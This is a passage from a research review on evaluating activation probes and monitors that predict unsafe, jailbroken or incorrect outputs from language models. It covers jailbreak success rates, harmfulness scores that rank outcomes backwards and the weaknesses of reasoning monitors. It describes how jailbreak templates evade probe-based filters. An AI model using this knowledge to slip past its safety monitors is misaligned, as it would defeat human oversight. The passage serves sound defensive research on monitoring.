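These percentages include prompts for which 19 of the 20 responses had the same label. Only 7% to 12% of prompts had fewer than 16 responses with the same label. The 20 settings also mix temperatures, and a prompt can have a different unsafe rate at each one. At a fixed temperature of 1, changing only the seed changed the label for 13% to 24% of prompts. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Rounding differences in the hardware probably explain some of these changes. Others came from the judge, which gave inconsistent labels to five identical Qwen 2.5 responses for each of nine prompts.

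In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge, Larsen found that the label of one randomly chosen response matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. An error of 7.5% may sound tolerable, but it matters more when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts have an unsafe rate of 0.02 and the other 100 have a rate of 0.6. One completion per prompt gives, on average:

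| Unsafe rate | Prompts | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The single label agrees with the majority outcome for 942 of the 1,000 prompts, slightly better than in Larsen's data. But almost a quarter of the "unsafe" labels belong to prompts that the model handles safely 98% of the time, and 40 of the 100 risky prompts are labeled "safe". The prompt-only ceiling on these labels is therefore an AUROC of only 0.86, which is what a probe would score if it gave each prompt its exact unsafe rate. Someone who expected 1.0 would wrongly attribute the difference to errors in the probe.

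Even among harmful prompts, topic and wording can help predict the unsafe rate. Requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than any other kind in Larsen's data, and the models complied with them unusually often. A classifier using only eight surface features, such as word count and average word length, predicted which prompts would be unstable with an AUROC of 0.73. A probe for unsafe rates therefore needs to beat such a baseline.

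### Evidence that prompt activations predict the outcome

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe at every layer of three models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, to predict refusal from the last prompt token. The best probes in the first half of each model classified 99.2% to 99.5% of test prompts correctly, which is among the highest figures for predicting refusal.

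They controlled for shortcuts more carefully than many researchers do. They used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones, and vice versa. They also kept prompts with similar embeddings on the same side of the train-test split, so a probe could not succeed by matching a test prompt to a near-copy in the training data. But they kept the original prompts alongside the rewritten ones, so some difference in style probably remained. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words, were already 88% to 89% accurate.

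The larger problem is how the prompts were labeled. The original prompts came from collections of harmful questions or a collection of ordinary instructions, and each rewritten prompt got the label that the rewriting model had aimed for. Collu and colleagues also removed borderline prompts, which other researchers had classed as harmful but an aligned model did not refuse. This makes the classes cleaner, but it removes the prompts for which harmfulness does not predict refusal.

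The label "refusal" thus describes a type of request. If one of the three models answered ten of the harmful test prompts, those ten would still have the label "refusal", and a probe that correctly predicted that the model would answer them would lose accuracy. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that one model may answer prompts that another refuses. Their result is good evidence that middle layers distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but it does not show whether a probe can find the harmful requests a model will answer.

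Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this more directly. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 types of attack, ran them on five models, and had a language model judge whether each response fulfilled the request. They fitted probes on the last prompt token, using equal numbers of successful and failed attempts. Because every request was harmful, a probe could not predict success just by recognising harm. The probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

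However, the training and test data contained the same types of attack, and some types succeed much more often than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median type succeeded 4% of the time and the most successful type 40%. A probe can use these differences by detecting only the type of attack. If half of the attempts in a balanced dataset came from types that succeed 80% of the time and the other half from types that succeed 20% of the time, identifying the type would be enough for 80% accuracy.

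When Kirch and colleagues tested probes on a type of attack left out of the training data, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, with no universal "jailbreak succeeds" direction. Another possible explanation is that the probes learned to identify types of attack. Either way, a developer should not expect such a probe to predict whether a new type of attack will succeed.

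He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, came closer to measuring the unsafe rate by using several answers per prompt. They trained networks to forecast the average activation over an answer from the prompt's activations alone. To predict behaviour, they fitted a probe on the activations of real answers and applied it to the forecast activations. They compared this method with a probe fitted directly on the prompt's activations.

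The test used 532 new prompts from WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that make language models behave unexpectedly. Qwen3.5-9B answered each prompt four times, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna labelled the answers for four groups of behaviours, including safety failures and deception. Both methods gave all four answers to a prompt the same probability, so the comparison shows only which method ranks prompts better.

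One type of forecast beat the direct probe for all four groups on the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged answers really show the behaviour. Some of the gains were small. On AUROC, at least one of the four types of forecast beat the direct probe for each group, but it was a different type each time. Choosing the best of four after the test favours the forecasts, so the AUROC result is weaker than it sounds.

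The forecast and the direct probe use the same prompt activations, so the forecast's advantage may come from having more training data. The forecasting networks trained on 500,000 ordinary chat prompts, which needed no behaviour labels, while the direct probe trained on 1,596 labelled prompts. If the extra data explains the advantage, the direct probe's weak performance does not show that the prompt's activations lack information about the unsafe rate.

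Much of this information may concern the prompt's text more than the answering model's internal state. He and Jiralerspong also forecast Qwen3.5-9B's answers from the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. These forecasts explained 81% of the variation in average answer activations between prompts, compared with 86% for forecasts from Qwen3.5-9B's own activations. These percentages describe answers in general, and the result could differ for unsafe behaviour. Still, a second model that reads the same prompt would be a useful control for measuring how well a predictor can do without the first model's activations.

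### When a harmfulness score ranks outcomes backwards

A score can be good at recognising harmful requests and still do worse than chance at predicting which of them will succeed. Luo and colleagues showed this with scores based on attention weights, which determine how strongly the computation at one token uses information from each earlier token. They measured the weights from the last prompt token to fixed positions near the start of the prompt and combined them into a score with decision trees. The scores are therefore not linear probes, but they raise the same question about what a test on harmful and harmless prompts can show.

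The training data were harmful and safe prompts from BeaverTails. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests was between 0.96 and 0.98 for five models on other BeaverTails prompts, and between 0.60 and 0.85 on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. The lower figures show that recognition of harm gets worse on unfamiliar prompts, but they don't show whether the score predicts what the model does.

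To test whether the harmfulness score predicts what the model does, Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. They used each request unchanged and with one of five kinds of added text. Llama 3.1 8B responded to every prompt, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses. The table gives the score's AUROC. In the last column, an AUROC above 0.5 would mean that requests that drew harmful responses tend to score higher.

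| Form of the request | Harmful against harmless requests | Among harmful requests: success against failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.936 | 0.128 (5 successes) |
| With added text | 0.803 | 0.220 (27 successes) |

The added text made harmful output more common but lowered the requests' harmfulness scores. An AUROC of 0.220 means that a failed request outscored a successful one in about 78% of comparisons. The 95% interval runs from 0.109 to 0.343, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. A stricter judge, which counted only 14 successes, gave the same value. Sampling five responses per prompt instead of one gave values between 0.20 and 0.25. Four other internal scores, including one based on how likely the model was to begin with a refusal, had AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248.

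The reversal varied in strength. The Llama-based score had an AUROC of 0.491 for the responses of Mistral, which answered most of the harmful requests even in plain form, and 0.359 on 350 WildJailbreak prompts given to Llama. Luo and colleagues tried 23 combinations of scores, models, attacks and judges. The interval was entirely below 0.5 in 12 of them and entirely above it in none. Because these combinations all reuse the same 200 requests, the researchers estimate that they amount to only two or three independent tests.

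A good detector of harm can produce a reversal. Suppose three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, and five harmful requests score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The model's refusals depend on the same quantity, and it refuses whenever the value is 6 or more. The score separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the model answers the harmful requests at 4 and 5 and refuses those at 6, 7 and 8, so among harmful requests the score's AUROC for predicting which ones get an answer is 0. The model answers the requests at 4 and 5 because it represents them as less harmful, which also gives them lower scores.

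Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the added text may weaken the features on which harmfulness scores depend and separately change how the model decides whether to comply, but their experiments do not isolate a cause.

Some of the reversal comes from differences between the five kinds of added text, much as differences between prompts affect a pooled AUROC. The 27 successes and 73 failures form 1,971 pairs, and only 15.4% compare two prompts with the same kind of text. When the researchers subtracted the average score for each kind, the AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.333, with an interval from 0.236 to 0.444. The ranking was still reversed, though less strongly.

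The same attention measurements also helped predict outcomes. When Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on success and failure instead of harm, its AUROC was 0.930 on requests absent from its training data and 0.875 when the kind of added text was new as well. On WildJailbreak, the AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier based on word frequencies. With the stricter judge's labels, the AUROC on the JailbreakBench requests fell to 0.883, and there were too few successes to tell whether the classifier's predictions reflected more than how often each kind of text succeeds.

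The contrast with a score trained on harm shows that the choice of training label matters a great deal, but a classifier trained on outcomes may still fail on some new attacks. The five kinds of text are fixed templates around a shared set of requests, and are probably more alike than the 35 types of attack that Kirch and colleagues used.

A probe may also miss the harmful request. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) fitted probes on the last token of plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests in plain form and inside jailbreak templates. The probes for three models caught about 95% of the plain requests, but when the same requests were in templates, they caught 87% for Mistral, 72% for Llama and 64% for OLMo 3. They also flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would have increased these false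 positives.

The missing information was often present earlier in the prompt. For 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the longer text, and the same probe scored that request as harmful every time. Taking the highest score over all tokens did not solve the problem, because it flagged every XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. A model of how the activations changed over the user's text caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. A probe can therefore do poorly because it reads only the last token, even when the information it needs is present earlier in the prompt.

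Doda's labels record whether a prompt contains a harmful request, so a miss does not mean that the model complied. Text added after the prompt can also change the outcome without changing the prompt's activations, so even a probe that estimated the unsafe rate perfectly from those activations would not detect the change.

### Ranking prompts by risk

For some decisions, a prompt's unsafe rate is what a developer needs to know. A system may have to choose which prompts to route to a more cautious model or which warrant a stronger monitor, and researchers looking for rare failures have to choose which prompts to sample hundreds of times. These decisions apply to whole prompts, so it does not matter that all completions of a prompt have the same score.

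The choice of training label matters here. Luo and colleagues simulated a filter that blocks prompts with high harmfulness scores. Its threshold flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts in separate data. Of the 100 harmful requests with added text, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. It still stopped about 2.6 times as many successes as random blocking would at the same false-alarm rate. The harmful requests that got past the filter had a success rate of 35%, compared with 27% for all 100.

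When the score trained on outcomes blocked the same share of these requests, only 6.2% of those that got through succeeded, or about 4 successes instead of 23. This shows how much a ranking by success can differ from a ranking by harm. It does not settle which filter would be better on live traffic, because the comparison fixes the number of harmful requests blocked but not the number of false alarms on harmless ones.

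Researchers can evaluate predicted unsafe rates directly by sampling several completions of each new prompt and comparing the fraction that are unsafe with the predicted rate. A rank correlation measures whether prompts with higher predictions tend to have higher observed rates. If the test set includes many harmless prompts with rates near zero, researchers should also report the correlation for harmful requests alone, for the same reason as with the AUROC.

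The number of completions limits how high the correlation can be. Let V be the variance of the true unsafe rates over prompts, and m the number of completions per prompt. Sampling adds mean[p(1 − p)]/m to the variance of the observed rates, so the ordinary correlation between the true and observed rates is

√( V / (V + mean[p(1 − p)]/m) )

If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then V is 1/12 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/6. Even perfect predictions would then have a correlation of only 0.58 with rates observed from one completion per prompt. This limit rises to 0.82 with four completions and 0.91 with ten. Sampling noise also limits rank correlations, though the limits differ.

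A correct ranking may be enough to decide which prompts to examine first. To set a budget or estimate how many unsafe responses to expect, developers also need calibration, meaning that predicted rates match observed ones. For example, among prompts with a predicted rate near 0.2, about 20% of completions should be unsafe. Calibration alone is not enough, because predicting the overall average rate for every prompt would be well calibrated but useless for ranking.

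A score can keep much of its ranking ability on new data while its calibration fails. Luo and colleagues measured this for harmful requests, not for unsafe rates. On WildJailbreak, the harmfulness score for Llama had an AUROC of 0.850, down from 0.985 on familiar data. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies rose from 0.045 to 0.366. Recalibrating the score on the familiar data reduced the gap on WildJailbreak to 0.146, which is still large for a score meant to be read as a probability.

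## Whether activations during generation add anything to the prompt

A probe on the response can score two completions of the same prompt differently once their tokens differ, so comparing them becomes informative. The comparison no longer tests prediction if the response already contains the text that determines its label.

### One response from start to finish

Suppose the car-door prompt has an unsafe rate p of 0.3. If the model finishes one response many times from the same first few tokens, the share of unsafe endings is q, the chance that this response will be unsafe. Before sampling starts, q is 0.3 for every completion. As the model writes, q moves towards 0 in some completions and towards 1 in others.

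An activation depends only on the tokens so far, so no probe at that point can rank completions better than q does. The derivation of the prompt-only ceiling therefore carries over, with q in place of the unsafe rate. For two random completions of the same prompt, with chances q and q′, the highest possible within-prompt AUROC is

1/2 + E|q − q′| / (4p(1 − p))

The table follows the car-door prompt with invented values of q.

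| Written so far | Chance q of an unsafe ending | Highest within-prompt AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 for every completion | 0.50 |
| The same few opening words in every completion | 0.3 for every completion | 0.50 |
| Half the completions ask whose car it is, half start on how locks work | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.74 |
| The whole response | 0 or 1 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, the AUROC is fixed at chance. In the third row, a probe can make a real prediction, and an AUROC of 0.70 would be close to the best possible. By the last row, the probe is classifying finished text. The same probe's AUROC could therefore rise from 0.50 to nearly 1.00 over one response. A within-prompt AUROC means little unless the researchers report where in the response they read the activations and whether the model had already written the answer.

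### Predicting harm from the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a monitor can use many activations before the answer exists. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used these activations to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They tested seven open-weight models on WildGuardTest, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and labelled the models' answers with a safety classifier. Their probe is a non-linear network that uses activations from many layers, over both the prompt and the reasoning.

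Keeping the largest value of each of the network's internal coordinates over all tokens gave an average AUROC of 92.5% across the seven models and four kinds of training data. Averaging over tokens gave 91.3%, and using only the last token gave 72.0%.

These are pooled AUROCs, and the description of the experiment does not give the number of completions per prompt. With one completion per prompt, there would be no same-prompt pairs, and with several, such pairs would make up at most 0.1% of the comparisons in a test set of 1,000 prompts. The 92.5% therefore does not show whether the probe detects that a particular completion will be unsafe or recognises risky prompts.

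The gap between 92.5% with the maximum and 72.0% with the last token doesn't show whether activations during generation add anything to the prompt either. The last token here is the end of the reasoning, not the end of the prompt, so 72.0% is not a prompt-only baseline. The maximum also covers the prompt's own tokens, so a high probe score on an alarming prompt can persist to the end. Part of the gap comes from the training data, since three of the four kinds use existing conversations without any reasoning by the model. The gap is smaller for probes trained on the model's own reasoning, labelled by its actual answers, which average 96.0% with the maximum and 85.5% with the last token.

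Chrabąszcz and colleagues also asked other language models to predict harm from the text of the reasoning, and the best of these judges averaged about 82%. The probes may have done better partly because they also had the prompt, while the judges received only the chain of thought. The researchers found that harm prediction improved as their classifier received more of the reasoning. The additional reasoning could have made the run's outcome clearer, but it could also have made the prompt's risk clearer, for instance because models often restate the request and discuss whether it is allowed.

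### Five chains of thought and five answers from each

Sampling at two levels can separate these possibilities. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts to four open-weight reasoning models. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and sampled five answers from each chain. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance).

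With equal numbers at each level, the variance of all these scores is the sum of three parts:

variance between prompts + variance between chains of one prompt + variance between answers from one chain

A probe at the end of the prompt can only account for differences between prompts, while one at the end of the reasoning could also account for differences between chains of thought from the same prompt. Neither can predict how two answers sampled from the same chain of thought will differ.

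One prompt asked for instructions on how to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, produced five different chains of thought for it, and the average scores of the answers that followed were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Answers from the same chain all received the same score, so the prompt's variance of 0.24 lies entirely between chains. Even a perfect probe at the end of the prompt could only give a probability of 0.4 that an answer would score 1, whereas the finished chain determined the score.

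For the whole set of prompts, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared average standard deviations:

| Model | Among all answers to a prompt | Among answers from one chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

They conclude that the chain influences whether the model refuses. The averages alone are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the standard deviation is lower on average within groups of five answers than within groups of 25, even if the chain has no influence. Suppose one of a prompt's 25 answers is harmful by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. Four of the five chains have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth has 0.40, so the average per chain is 0.08. This effect could explain much of the drop for Qwen3-8B, but the drop for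 GPT-OSS-20B is too steep to explain this way. The effect also can't explain the pattern for the identity-theft prompt. If each answer to that prompt were an independent draw with a 40% chance of compliance, all five chains would each have five matching answers only about five times in a million.

To find where in a chain the outcome settles, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut, which amounts to measuring q. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended strongly on the chain. The outcome often settled with the first sentence in the distilled Llama model, and more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training.

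Small differences in the wording of the opening could change the score greatly. For the identity-theft prompt, 15 continuations of an opening in which the model is "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" had an average score of 0.98. The average was 0.00 for an opening in which someone was asking how to do it, and 0.07, 0.87 and 0.18 for three other openings. If these five averages are treated as values of q and the openings as equally common, the formula above gives a ceiling of 0.95, so a probe could in principle rank completions of this prompt almost perfectly after a single sentence.

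A reader of that sentence could do the same. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, which suggests that much of the information is in the words and not specific to one model's activations. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test a probe as a predictor, so their results show how much there was to predict on selected prompts, but not how much of it a probe would detect.

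They did use activations to find a direction associated with refusal, which they then removed to see whether the models would comply. When finding this direction from activations at the end of the prompt, they kept a prompt only if at least 80% of its answers scored below 0.2 or at least 80% scored above 0.8. This rule gives two clearly separated groups and makes sense for their purpose, but it discards the prompts whose outcomes vary most between runs, including the identity-theft prompt, which had three refusing chains and two complying ones.

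Filtering a probe evaluation's test prompts in this way would favour prompt-only scores. If half of the remaining prompts had an unsafe rate of 0.05 and the other half 0.95, a prompt-only score could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.95. Filtering chains instead of prompts partly avoids this problem. For their second direction, the researchers used chains whose five answers all agreed, so one prompt could supply both refusing and complying examples.

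### An early signal that vanishes within problems

Two detailed same-prompt tests of early activations concern whether answers to mathematics and logic questions are correct, which a program can check. Bulut built on a result by David (2025), who predicted from a reasoning model's first four output tokens whether it would solve a problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. David's data had one attempt per problem, whereas Bulut used a public collection of 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 problems and ran the stored texts back through the model to obtain activations.

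A linear probe applied after four generated tokens reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, which reproduces the earlier result. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) and stayed close to 0.5 at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled figure uses eight attempts at every problem, while the within-problem figure uses all attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. Those 22 problems contain 94% of all failures, so the selection left out little data that a within-problem test could have used.

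The pooled AUROC also fell as the response went on, to 0.59 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. Bulut attributes this to information about the problem fading from the most recent activations. If this also happens in safety monitoring, it might partly explain why last-token probes are weak on WildGuardTest, because a maximum over all tokens would retain information from the prompt's activations.

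A separate analysis predicted whether each attempt would succeed without using the attempt itself. It covered 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems, and scored each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in papers on activation probes. On 64 science questions with 256 attempts each, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.917.

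### A small gain with a wide interval

Bulut also ran a preregistered test in which two small models attempted MATH problems. A baseline predicted success from information available before generation began: the benchmark's difficulty grade, the topic, a few counts from the problem's text and which model was answering. A second predictor used the same information plus fifteen summaries of the first 512 generated tokens, such as how uncertain the model's next-token probabilities were and how much its activations changed from token to token.

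On the held-out problems, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853. The gain of 0.026 has a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.167. (A second outcome, whether fresh attempts usually succeed within 4,096 tokens, gave −0.090, with an interval from −0.213 to +0.033.)

The test detected no gain, but with only 33 runs on 17 problems it could not rule one out. At the upper end of the interval, early signals would raise the AUROC to 0.995, which is almost perfect prediction. To show that a gain is negligible, a researcher has to set a margin beforehand, say 0.02 in either direction, and then obtain an interval entirely within it. Bulut sets no such margin and says that the result doesn't demonstrate equivalence. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of problems, so an interval that narrow would take about 30 times as many problems, or some 500.

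The design also limited what the experiment could find. For one of the two models, the baseline already ranked the 16 test runs perfectly, which left no room for improvement. The fifteen summaries also contain much less information than the full activations, so a probe on the activations might have found a signal that the summaries missed. The within-problem result is better evidence that early signals are weak on these mathematics problems, because it comes from 5,632 attempts and has a much narrower interval.

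### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a clear within-question signal on a different task, Horizon Logic. In this task, the model reads a short list of facts and if-then rules and has to decide whether they make a given statement true, make it false or leave it open. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning that it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times.

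In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe received everything before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". An audit showed that 56% of the responses stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore moved the cutoff to 48 tokens into the response and excluded responses that a detector flagged as already containing an answer.

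On a first set of questions, the probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Question difficulty explained much of that lead. On 1,164 further questions, a baseline that used token confidence and six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, reached 0.681, and the activations alone reached 0.683. Combining the activations with the baseline's inputs gave 0.734, which is 0.053 more than the baseline (interval −0.006 to 0.109).

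Comparing answers to the same question removes question difficulty as a confound. In 73 held-out pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, drawn from 43 questions, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline did so 52% of the time. Its six question facts are identical for both answers in a pair, so it could distinguish them only by token confidence. Kirin had planned this comparison before generating the data. A later check on all 237 pairs gave 71% for the probe.

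The probe's success depended on which response in a pair stated its final answer first. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect response did, and the probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly. In the other 52 pairs, it ranked 52% correctly. The answers nearly always came after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so this is still a forecast. The probe seems to forecast that the model will answer early and be wrong, which Kirin suggests is consistent with the model hurrying. This check followed the main result, so it is more tentative.

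The activations had no clear advantage over the text. A word-frequency classifier that used the same tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model ranked 72% correctly. The probe's result has also not been confirmed elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics problems and 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of the model. The intervals for both figures include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

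These results are compatible with Bulut's. The logic responses had a limit of 448 tokens, so 48 tokens could be a tenth of a response or more, while many of the mathematics attempts ran to thousands of tokens. Early in a long calculation, q may still be close to the problem's overall success rate.

### What centring removes

A probe fitted on raw activations from many prompts may miss a within-prompt signal because differences between prompts dominate its weights. Centring removes those differences before fitting by subtracting the average activation across a prompt's completions from the activation of each completion.

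Suppose prompt A has nine unsafe completions and one safe one, and prompt B has one unsafe and nine safe. Each activation has two coordinates. The first is 10 for every completion of A and 0 for every completion of B, and the second is 1 for unsafe completions and 0 for safe ones. The average unsafe activation is (9, 1) and the average safe one is (1, 0), so the difference of class means is (8, 1), which mostly separates the two prompts. Centring subtracts each prompt's mean activation from its completions' activations, which makes the first coordinate 0 everywhere. The difference of means is then (0, 0.36), which lies entirely along the coordinate that separates safe from unsafe completions.

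The general formula shows which prompts determine the result. Suppose k of a prompt's m completions are unsafe, and δ is the difference between its average unsafe and average safe activations. With U unsafe and S safe completions in all, the direction after centring is

w = (1/U + 1/S) × Σ [k(m − k)/m] δ

where the sum runs over prompts. A prompt with only safe or only unsafe completions has k(m − k) = 0 and contributes nothing. The other prompts count according to how evenly their outcomes are split.

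Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested whether activations in diffusion language models reveal if a program is correct. These models fill in a partly masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers kept only programming problems with both passing and failing attempts and centred the activations within each problem. They then fitted a difference-of-means probe, keeping all attempts at a problem on the same side of the train-test split.

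For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.842, about the same as the 0.838 obtained from the model's confidence in its tokens. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe reached 0.677 and token confidence reached 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison has only 95 attempts at 19 problems, because for most of the 120 problems the attempts were all correct or all incorrect. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same scores that they reported, which tends to inflate the result. The probe averaged activations over finished code, so it corresponds to the last row of the timeline. Its result shows that, with the problem held fixed, correctness can be read from the activations once the program exists.

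Bulut applied centring early in the response. The centred probe's AUROC was at chance after four tokens (0.490) but reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588. The original probe had not detected this small signal. Probes fitted separately to each problem found strong signals after four tokens in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. These three problems have little effect on the average because it weights problems by their failures, and they account for only 84 of the 2,178. If the AUROC were 0.85 on these problems and 0.50 on the others, the average would be 0.51. In two of the three, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model answered with little reasoning, much like the early wrong answers in the logic task.

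A developer cannot centre the activations from a single live request, because the average over one completion is that completion, and subtracting it leaves zero for every coordinate. The developer could sample several extra responses to each request, but that would take far more compute than the probe. Even then, centring would remove the average difference between a prompt whose responses are all unsafe and one whose responses are all safe, since the centred scores average zero for both. A developer can still apply the fitted direction to uncentred activations, but the scores then include each prompt's offset, which can make a single threshold less reliable across prompts.

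### From correct answers to unsafe ones

Bulut's warning about pooled AUROCs applies to safety probes too, but the early signal may not be the same size for them. Whether a long calculation succeeds can depend on steps the model has not yet taken, whereas the first sentence of reasoning sometimes determines whether the model refuses. An early probe could therefore predict refusals much better than it predicts correct answers. The AUROC of 0.698 in *REACT*'s small same-prompt test is compatible with this, although wording or length could also explain it.

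Other unsafe outputs may resemble mathematical errors more closely. If a model inserts a vulnerability near the end of a long program, the early tokens may contain little sign of it. A within-prompt probe may also have less to predict in models with strong safety training. GPT-OSS-20B's answers to most prompts varied little, so the prompt usually determined the outcome.

Activations would be most useful where the text gives no warning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that the reasoning and the answer differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Their probe caught about 40% of the harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning, at a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate. Someone reading only the reasoning might have missed these cases, but the probe's input also reflected the prompt, and an alarming prompt could have produced the same scores.

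## How to design and read an evaluation

Before collecting data, researchers need to plan comparisons that can show whether a probe is detecting an alarming prompt or a response that is going wrong. For example, if they collect only one completion per prompt, they cannot later compare different completions of the same prompt.

### State what the probe predicts and when

An evaluation should first define what a label of 1 means, because each prediction target requires different test cases. Testing a monitor for harmful requests requires harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Testing a predictor of unsafe output rates requires harmful prompts that the model answers at different rates, and testing a predictor of individual outcomes requires safe and unsafe completions of the same prompt.

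The readout position has to be one that a monitor could identify while the model is still writing, such as token 20. A position a quarter of the way through the response doesn't qualify, because nobody knows the length until the response ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by rebuilding a published failure predictor for coding agents. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about as much of the run to work with. The final length of the run alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the advantage probably came from information about the length.

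Tests at late positions also leave out short responses, which have already ended. To compare an early position with a late one, researchers should use the same completions at both.

### Sample several completions and split by prompt

Sampling several completions per prompt lets evaluators estimate unsafe rates and compare completions of the same prompt. Rare behaviour requires more completions, because even twenty will include an unsafe one for only 64% of prompts with an unsafe rate of 0.05. The sampling settings should match those of the system the probe will monitor, since the unsafe rates depend on them.

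Researchers should put all completions of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe can't predict test labels by recognizing prompts from training. If the prompts come from several collections, researchers should also hold out whole collections, because new prompts from a familiar collection share its incidental features. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, every harmful prompt from one collection ended with a full stop, and most of the harmless instructions did not. A rule based only on the last character would have separated the two almost perfectly, so the study removed the final punctuation from all prompts.

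### Fit baselines that use only the prompt

A probe's AUROC means little without the AUROCs of simpler predictors on the same split. At least four are worth fitting: a classifier on the prompt's words, one on its length, one on the name of the dataset it came from, and a probe at the end of the prompt. If any of these matches the main probe, the main probe's AUROC is no evidence that it detects anything beyond what the simpler predictor uses.

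Evaluators can easily overlook how well the name of a prompt's collection predicts the outcome. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tests predictions of whether AI agents will succeed at tasks from many benchmarks. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.937 for difficulties estimated from the agents' actual results. Even giving every task the same difficulty reached 0.715, because the predictions also used each agent's ability. A safety evaluation that combines several models therefore needs a baseline that uses only the identity of the model answering.

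For a probe on the response, researchers should also test the length of the text up to the readout position as a predictor. On one set of coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared activation probes with three measures of how long the run had been so far. At all four points tested, the length measures' pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's. Within tasks, the length measures had an AUROC of about 0.50.

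Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that it beats the strongest prompt-feature baseline, and requires the margin to exceed the variation between cross-validation folds. Kazei gave small models factual questions, many of which they could not answer, and probed the last prompt token to predict whether a model would refuse or confidently give a wrong answer. These refusals concern missing knowledge, not safety. The four baselines used word frequencies, numerical features of the text, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus a category for expected difficulty.

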